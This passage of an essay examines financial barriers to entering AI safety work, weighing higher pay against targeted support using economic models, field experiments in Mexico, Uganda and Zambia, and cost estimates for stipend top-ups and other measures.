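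A slow hiring process also uses up applicants' savings. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Someone who had already resigned and spent $2,000 a month would have used $16,000 before getting an answer. An applicant with only three months' savings has to withdraw or take other work, even if hiring managers see the process as careful selection on merit.

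### Two explanations for the same skew

Suppose a future survey with the right questions found that 80 of every 100 people in AI safety came from better-off families. The table gives two possible explanations, that poorer people can't afford to enter or that fewer of them ever consider it.

| | Cost keeps people out | Few people hear of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Better-off people who consider entering | 200 | 200 |
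| Poorer people who consider entering | 200 | 50 |
| Share of the better-off who get in | 40% | 40% |
| Share of the poorer who get in | 10% | 40% |
| Better-off entrants | 80 | 80 |
| Poorer entrants | 20 | 20 |

If cost is the reason, enough financial support could raise the poorer group's success rate to 40% and bring in 60 more people. If the reason is that few people hear of the field, the same support would bring in nobody new, though it would help the 20 who were coming anyway. Researchers can't tell these cases apart by surveying only people already in the field.

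Records from each stage could show where people from poorer families drop out. The people who take BlueDot Impact's free introductory courses are a reasonable starting group. If half of them came from poorer families but only a fifth of fellows did, something between the course and the fellowship would be holding poorer people back. If a fifth of both groups did, the cause would lie before the course. A fall between the two stages wouldn't prove that money was responsible, since poorer applicants might also have less research experience or fewer contacts. Programmes would need to ask people who withdrew or turned down a place why they did.

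A field with the same mix of family backgrounds as the general population could still exclude people through cost, because parents' education is a weak guide to how much money an adult has. A software engineer whose parents left school at 16 may have $100,000 saved, while a doctor's daughter with two children and a mortgage may have almost nothing saved and no help from her parents.

Unpaid months could put off half of all single parents, whatever their background, without much changing the share of first-generation graduates in AI safety. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026) mentions a mentor who is leaving the field because she has family obligations and needs to earn money. Her parents' education could not have predicted that. To find people like her, surveyors would have to ask about savings, debts and dependants, and reach people who have already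 left.

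## Higher pay and other ways to widen access

If some capable people stay out of AI safety because they can't afford to enter, higher pay is the most direct remedy. Many people in the field doubt this remedy because they think it would also attract applicants who care more about the money than the work.

### The argument over modest pay

On a fixed budget, lower stipends and salaries pay for more people. Defenders of modest pay also think it attracts a more committed mix of applicants, because it puts off people who want easy money, and anyone who gives up a technology salary for a small stipend probably cares about the work. Commitment matters a lot in a small nonprofit, where one researcher may choose which questions to study and one operations manager may hire the next five people. If both joined mainly for the salary, the organisation could move away from its original purpose without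 anyone deciding that it should.

Donors may also object to high pay. In the comments on the EA Forum post *A Framework for Thinking about the EA Labor Market*, its author recalled a talk by a researcher who accepted that a charity's chief executive might do better work after flying first class. As a donor, the researcher would still have resented walking past the executive on the way to economy.

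The post itself argues that willingness to accept low pay is a poor sign of altruism or of fit for a job. Experienced people usually have better-paid alternatives, and more of them have children and mortgages, so low pay puts them off more than it does recent graduates. The author thinks some people would be about as happy with 60% of the market rate as with 90%, while others could consider the job only at 90%. Some of those who need 90% are just as able and committed but have bigger student loans or poorer parents.

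Two commenters on the post described other drawbacks. One warned that low salaries may select for dedication but also for weaker candidates, who have no better options. The other had worked at a nonprofit where colleagues judged each other's commitment by their finances. They might dismiss one person's job as a hobby because their spouse earned well, and admire someone whose electricity had been cut off.

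*Remuneration in Effective Altruism*, another EA Forum post, argues for substantial average pay and for extra money to draw people into the most useful jobs. A commenter who runs a nonprofit found it odd that very altruistic people would insist on $150,000 a year before doing valuable work. The commenter also asked whether a higher salary at one organisation attracted new people or only drew them from other organisations. The author had only anecdotes in reply and called for proper research. A later commenter suggested that a committed person could take the higher salary and donate the difference, although some of it would be lost to tax.

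The Long-Term Future Fund's rule of paying about 70% of an industry salary was a compromise between these positions. In the comments on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 Grant Recommendations* (2023), a reader asked why the fund didn't match academic pay, since most of its individual grantees seemed to be doing academic research. Another replied that much of professors' compensation is prestige and tenure, whereas a fund can offer only money.

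### When low pay selects for commitment

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, by the economists Besley and Ghatak, formalised the case for modest pay. Its motivated agents are workers who benefit personally when their organisation's mission succeeds, such as a doctor who wants to save lives. An employer who can't observe effort can pay a bonus for success, but a motivated worker needs a smaller one because success is already worth something to them.

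Ghatak (2026), in *Incentives and Organizational Design with Motivated Agents*, gives a simple version. Suppose a successful project is worth 1 to the employer. The worker gets a bonus b if it succeeds and values the success itself at θ. If the worker's effort e is also the chance of success, and effort costs them e²/2, they do best by choosing

e = b + θ

The employer then gets the most, after paying the bonus, by setting

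b = (1 − θ) / 2

A worker who cares only about money (θ = 0) gets a bonus of 0.5 and succeeds half the time. A worker with θ = 0.4 gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 70% of the time.

The result changes when workers have good alternatives. If both workers could get a job elsewhere worth 0.32 to them, the employer would have to offer a bonus of 0.8 to the money-minded one but only 0.4 to the motivated one. Both would then succeed 80% of the time, so the motivated worker would do the same work for half the bonus.

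The model depends on assumptions that rarely hold for newcomers to AI safety. Besley and Ghatak assume that employers can see how motivated each worker is, that all workers are equally able, and that no worker has any wealth. Because of the last assumption, the model can't show whether savings lead some people to accept lower pay than others. The employer must also pay every worker at least a minimum to live on, so the model doesn't support unpaid study or stipends below living costs. Ghatak lists as an open question how employers can select for both motivation and ability when they can observe neither.

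Adding savings to the picture shows when each side of the argument is right. The minimum acceptable stipend is the lowest payment at which a given person would still take part. It is the larger of two amounts:

max(c − h, y − m)

Here c is the person's monthly living costs, h is monthly help from savings or family, y is what they could earn in another job, and m is how much of that pay they would give up to do this work. The table applies this to five invented people who could each earn $6,000 a month elsewhere.

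| Person | Living costs | Help | Would give up | Minimum acceptable stipend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed, with savings | $3,000 | $2,500 | $4,500 | $1,500 |
| Committed, no savings | $3,000 | $0 | $4,500 | $3,000 |
| Less committed, with savings | $3,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 | $3,500 |
| Less committed, no savings | $3,000 | $0 | $2,500 | $3,500 |
| Committed parent, no savings | $5,000 | $0 | $4,500 | $5,000 |

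A stipend of $2,000 attracts only the committed person with savings. At $3,000, which is just enough for a single person to live on, the committed single people come whether or not they have savings, and the less committed ones stay away. Modest pay therefore selects for commitment here, but if people can't live on it, it also selects for savings.

But a flat stipend high enough for the parent also attracts everyone else. Paying everyone $3,000 and adding $2,000 for the parent would bring in all three committed people and nobody else. Real applicants aren't so neatly grouped, and nobody can observe m, but the example suggests that covering people's living costs is a different policy from offering enough money to tempt them to apply.

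### Three experiments with advertised jobs

No one seems to have run an experiment on pay in AI safety. Economists have run several on pay for public service jobs in poorer countries, where the same worry about motivation comes up.

#### Mexico

In 2011 the Mexican government recruited 350 community development agents to work in some of the country's poorest and most violent areas. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012) studied the recruitment drive in *Strengthening State Capabilities*. According to *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, 65 of the 106 recruitment sites, chosen at random, advertised 5,000 pesos a month and the other 41 advertised 3,750. Applicants had averaged 4,276 pesos in their last job, between the two advertised wages.

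All 2,254 applicants sat a three-hour exam. Those from the high-wage sites scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an IQ test and had earned 22% more in their previous jobs. They also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on a measure of motivation for public service. The difference in motivation is small, but defenders of modest pay would expect it to go the other way.

The government then offered jobs to randomly chosen eligible applicants. About 43% accepted at the lower wage and 58% at the higher one. At the lower wage, people were less likely to accept a job far from home, but distance made almost no difference at the higher wage. The researchers didn't study how well anyone did the job.

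Dal Bó and colleagues estimated the elasticity of labour supply at around 2, so an employer who raises pay by 10% can hire about 20% more people. Suppose the same held for a nonprofit with ten researchers on $130,000 each. To hire an eleventh, it would have to raise pay by about 5%, and to be fair it would probably have to give the other ten the same rise. Its wage bill would go from $1.3 million to about $1.5 million, so the extra researcher would cost about $200,000.

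#### Uganda

Deserranno (2015), in *Essays in Development Economics*, found the opposite effect on motivation. BRAC, a large nonprofit, was recruiting women in rural Uganda as part-time health promoters, who visited households to give health advice and check on pregnant women. They earned money only by selling goods such as soap, salt and cooking oil at a small margin. Earnings varied a lot, so BRAC could truthfully advertise different amounts. According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, leaflets in some villages advertised earnings of up to 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), in others up to 30,000, and in others at least 7,000 (about $2).

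The high-pay leaflet drew about three applicants per vacancy and the low-pay leaflet about two. But women who had volunteered in health before were 36% less likely to apply if they saw the high-pay leaflet, while women who had never volunteered were three times as likely. Deserranno invited the 301 promoters BRAC appointed to donate privately to a health charity, and those who had answered the high-pay leaflet gave 55% less than those who had answered the low-pay one.

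Over two years, 27% of the promoters left, and the rate was 14 percentage points higher among high-pay recruits than low-pay ones. The low-pay recruits also performed better, carrying out more checks on mothers before and after birth. BRAC has since changed its recruitment to emphasise volunteering and play down earnings.

Disappointment may explain part of the difference in departures. The leaflets changed what people expected to earn but not what they could earn, so high-pay recruits were more likely to find that the job paid less than they had hoped. Controlling for how socially motivated the promoters were reduced the gap in departures by 40%, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. With a sample of 301 promoters, it is very uncertain how much of the gap came from disappointment.

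#### Zambia

*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of advertising career prospects rather than higher pay. In 2010 the Zambian government was hiring two health assistants for each of 167 rural communities. In half of its 48 districts, recruitment posters invited people to "boost your career" and listed more senior jobs such as nurse. In the other half, the posters asked whether people wanted to serve their community. Neither poster mentioned a wage. All recruits trained together for a year and learned about the same career opportunities, so differences in their later work came mainly from who had applied.

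Applicants who saw the career poster were, on average, more able and less motivated to help others. But the most able applicants were equally motivated whichever poster they saw, and the selection panels mostly chose from them. Recruits from the career districts made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, the share of children under five who were underweight fell by 25%.

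The prospect of promotion changed who applied, even though few recruits used the career ladder. By 2019, five of the original 307 had applied for higher-level training and three had won places. A programme that advertised jobs its graduates rarely got would risk disappointing them, as BRAC may have disappointed its recruits.

When a job pays more, its ablest applicants can be just as committed as before. Suppose the most committed people would give up to $4,000 a month in pay to do a job. If the job pays $6,000, the ablest applicants are people who could earn $10,000 elsewhere, and only the most committed of those apply. Raising pay to $8,000 attracts people who could earn $12,000, but again only the most committed of them. People who could earn $10,000 now apply even if they would give up only $2,000, so the average applicant is less committed. An employer who picks at random therefore gets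 less committed recruits, while one who picks the ablest gets abler recruits who are just as committed as before.

#### Why the results differ

| | Mexico | Uganda | Zambia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Government development agent | Nonprofit health promoter who also sells goods | Government health assistant |
| What the advertisements varied | Wage, by a third | Expected earnings, from about $2 to $59 a month | Career prospects or community service |
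| Applicants under the better offer | Abler, slightly more motivated | More numerous, less motivated | Abler, less motivated on average |
| Performance of those hired | Not studied | Worse | Better |

Deserranno explains the Ugandan result by arguing that pay acts as a signal when people don't know a job. BRAC was new to the villages, and its health promoters split their time between visiting the sick and selling groceries. About 40% of people who saw the low-pay leaflet thought promoters did the job mainly to earn money. The high-pay leaflet raised this to about 47%. Someone who wanted to help the sick could reasonably conclude from the higher pay that the job was mostly sales. In Mexico and Zambia, people probably had a clearer idea of what a government job involved.

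Established AI safety programmes look more like the Mexican case than the Ugandan one. Applicants to MATS can read about its research and past fellows, so they don't have to guess what it does from the stipend. MATS's latest increase, 28%, is also close to the 33% wage gap in the Mexican case, whereas the highest figure on the Ugandan leaflets was almost 29 times the lowest. A new, unknown organisation would have more reason to worry about what applicants would infer from a very high salary.

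The Zambian result is encouraging for programmes that accept about 5% of applicants, because they select heavily on ability. But it depends on selectors recognising the ablest people, and MATS's application scores only roughly predict who later does well. If selection is partly luck, some of the less committed people whom higher pay attracts will get in. The example also assumes that people's other job offers reflect their ability, which is only partly true.

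The experiments are evidence against the claim that higher pay generally attracts less committed people. However, none of the researchers tested whether better offers brought in people who had previously lacked the savings to apply. A salaried job also differs from a three-month fellowship because people may have to leave a salaried job to take the fellowship.

### Support for particular costs

Paying everyone more is an expensive way to help the few who couldn't otherwise come. The table lists more targeted measures, with rough cost estimates based on the examples that follow.

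| Measure | Barrier it removes | Who still misses out | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need-based top-up | Costs above the standard stipend | People who won't ask | $6,000 for a 12-week fellowship |
| Dependants' allowance | Childcare or care for a relative | People with debts but no dependants | $6,000 for three months |
| Payment in advance | Rent and deposits due before the first payment | People with no place or grant | Under $100 |
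| Paid part-time project | Lost shifts and childcare | People with no free hours | $2,400 for 120 hours |
| Paid trial task | Having no work to show a funder | People who need months of study first | $800 for 20 hours |
| Two-year contract | Fear of losing an income within a year | People who can't get the job | $6,500 to $26,000 |
| Regional programme | Moving, visas and high rents | People whose next step is abroad | About $600 for a Saturday course |

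#### Top-ups and allowances

MATS's 2023 alumni survey gives a rough idea of what a need-based top-up would save. About 15% of respondents said that $4,800 a month was too low, or 18 people in a cohort of 120. Giving them $6,000 each would cost $108,000, compared with $720,000 for the whole cohort. The difference would pay for nearly 32 more stipends at the winter 2027 rate, although extra fellows also need housing and supervision. The survey left out people who had ruled themselves out, so more than 18 would probably ask for a top-up. If 60 did, the top-ups would still cost half as much as a rise for everyone.

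In 2026, need-based support in AI safety mostly consists of small sums and informal arrangements. For example, AI Safety Camp offers stipends to people from low-income countries, the Centre for Effective Altruism offers travel support, and GovAI invites people to write in about its Washington salary.

A dependants' allowance is simpler to run because fellows have to prove that they have a child or a relative in care but don't have to give details about their savings. If childcare costs $2,000 a month and 10 of 120 fellows need it for three months, the total is $60,000, or $500 per fellow across the cohort. Coefficient Giving lets grant applicants include childcare in their budgets, but the large fellowships don't advertise a separate allowance.

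#### The trouble with need tests

Asking for bank statements is intrusive, and they don't always show who needs help. A 30-year-old may have wealthy parents who refuse to support them. Checking documents also takes time, and a fellow who has to give notice at work can't wait long for an answer. Some people will be too embarrassed to ask for help, or will fear that asking makes them look less serious.

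A programme can reduce these problems by asking only after making an offer and by keeping the answers from mentors. It could also take people's word for it, as AI Safety Camp did when it offered stipends only to people who said the money would help. Some would claim money they didn't need, but if 12 people did so alongside the 18 in the MATS example, the top-ups would cost $180,000, a quarter of what a rise for everyone would cost.

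A commenter on the labour market post had heard of organisations that set a maximum salary and ask each applicant how much they need to be satisfied. This saves money, but it rewards people who are comfortable asking for more. It can also leave two people with different pay for the same work, which may cause resentment in a permanent job but is probably less of a risk in a three-month fellowship.

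Top-ups should also appear next to the stipend. In all three experiments, the advertisement affected who applied. A parent who closes the page because the stipend is too low won't find out that the programme would have paid more.

#### Payment in advance

Some people could afford to do a fellowship if they had help with the first month's expenses. A newcomer to Berkeley may need $3,000 for a deposit and the first month's rent. If a programme advanced that sum from the stipend, its only costs would be interest and any money lost to fellows who took the advance and didn't come. Three months' interest at 5% a year is about $38. If one fellow in a hundred kept the advance and didn't come, that would add $30 per person.

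The same applies to small grants. BlueDot Impact still pays its Rapid Grants after recipients submit a claim, whereas the conference EAGxCDMX could give some attendees travel money beforehand. Funders reasonably worry that recipients won't do the work they promised, but could pay half at the start and half on completion. A person with £80 in the bank could then begin a £600 experiment, if they planned it so that the first £300 covered as much of the work as possible.

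#### Paid part-time work and trial tasks

The Federation of American Scientists' policy fellowship and MATS's half-time option both pay for part-time work, but SPAR and most similar programmes don't. At $20 an hour, a mentee who worked ten hours a week for twelve weeks would earn $2,400. Paying 500 SPAR mentees that amount would cost $1.2 million a round, or much less if SPAR paid only those who asked.

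For a nurse who works weekend shifts, $2,400 could replace much of the pay lost by dropping some of them. It wouldn't help someone who spends every free hour caring for a relative, unless they could use it to hire help.

Paid trial tasks are meant for people who have no finished research to show. A funder could offer 20 hours at $40 an hour for a small replication or a policy memo. Testing 75 people this way would cost $60,000, slightly less than BlueDot's average Career Transition Grant. The MATS Residency's paid work tests are for established researchers it has already shortlisted, but beginners would need a paid task before shortlisting. Applicants can now have an AI model do much of a small coding task, so it would be useful for the test to include a short conversation about the choices they made.

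#### Unpaid internships

Coefficient Giving may support someone through an unpaid internship at a think tank, but this helps only people who know about the grant and can wait for a decision. If the think tank paid interns $20 an hour for twelve full-time weeks, each would cost it $9,600. Every applicant would see the pay in the advertisement, and interns would not also have to win a grant.

The US Congress began giving its members' offices money for interns in 2019, and the White House first paid its interns in 2022. Pay can widen the range of people who apply, but an office that still picks interns through personal contacts may end up with much the same interns. To tell whether a reform had worked, an employer would need to compare the family backgrounds of both applicants and interns before and after it.

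#### Longer contracts

*On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent*, a blog post that grew out of interviews with senior people who check the safety of AI systems, recommends at least two years of funding for mid-career jobs. A family with a mortgage can't plan around a 12-month job, and a current employer will usually try hard to keep a good employee. The post also notes that large foundations give their own staff secure jobs and good salaries, while the projects they fund often can't.

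Funders prefer short grants because they can stop paying when a project fails. Suppose one in five people on $130,000 a year proved unsuited to the job after twelve months. Guaranteeing everyone a second year would waste an average of $26,000 per person funded. The blog post suggests reviews at 6 and 12 months. If people who failed the 12-month review left with three months' pay, the average cost would fall to $6,500. This would give people less security than a two-year guarantee, but much more than a grant that ends with no further pay.

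The MATS Residency and Coefficient Giving's Navigators Incubator come closest to this, but both choose experienced people. The parent on LessWrong who wouldn't take a 6 to 12 month grant would first need enough of a track record to get into either program.

#### Regional programmes

People who train close to home avoid needing a visa, paying a second rent and much of the difficulty of arranging childcare. TARA's Saturday course in Australia offered local training for roughly US$600 per participant. Most participants in ML4Good's camps have to pay for their own travel, which could be the largest expense for a student who lives far away.

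Coefficient Giving funds ILINA, the Initiative for Longtermism in Africa, which trains people for AI governance research and policy work. Cecil Abungu, one of Coefficient Giving's grantees, works with ILINA and hopes to help more Africans into the field. Raising the stipend of a London programme wouldn't help people who never apply because they haven't heard of it, but a programme like ILINA can teach some of them.

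Local courses help less with the next step, since a graduate in Nairobi may face the same visa and moving costs a year later. Programmes could reduce this problem by paying local mentors and keeping graduates on as part-time researchers, though experienced mentors are scarce even in Berkeley.

New regional programmes need start-up money. BlueDot's Seed Grants pay for the first 6 to 12 months of a new project, and the 19 awarded so far average about $79,000. At TARA's cost per head, an average grant would pay for about six courses of 21 people if the organisers' time were free. BlueDot can't send the money to India, so a course in Bangalore would need another funder.
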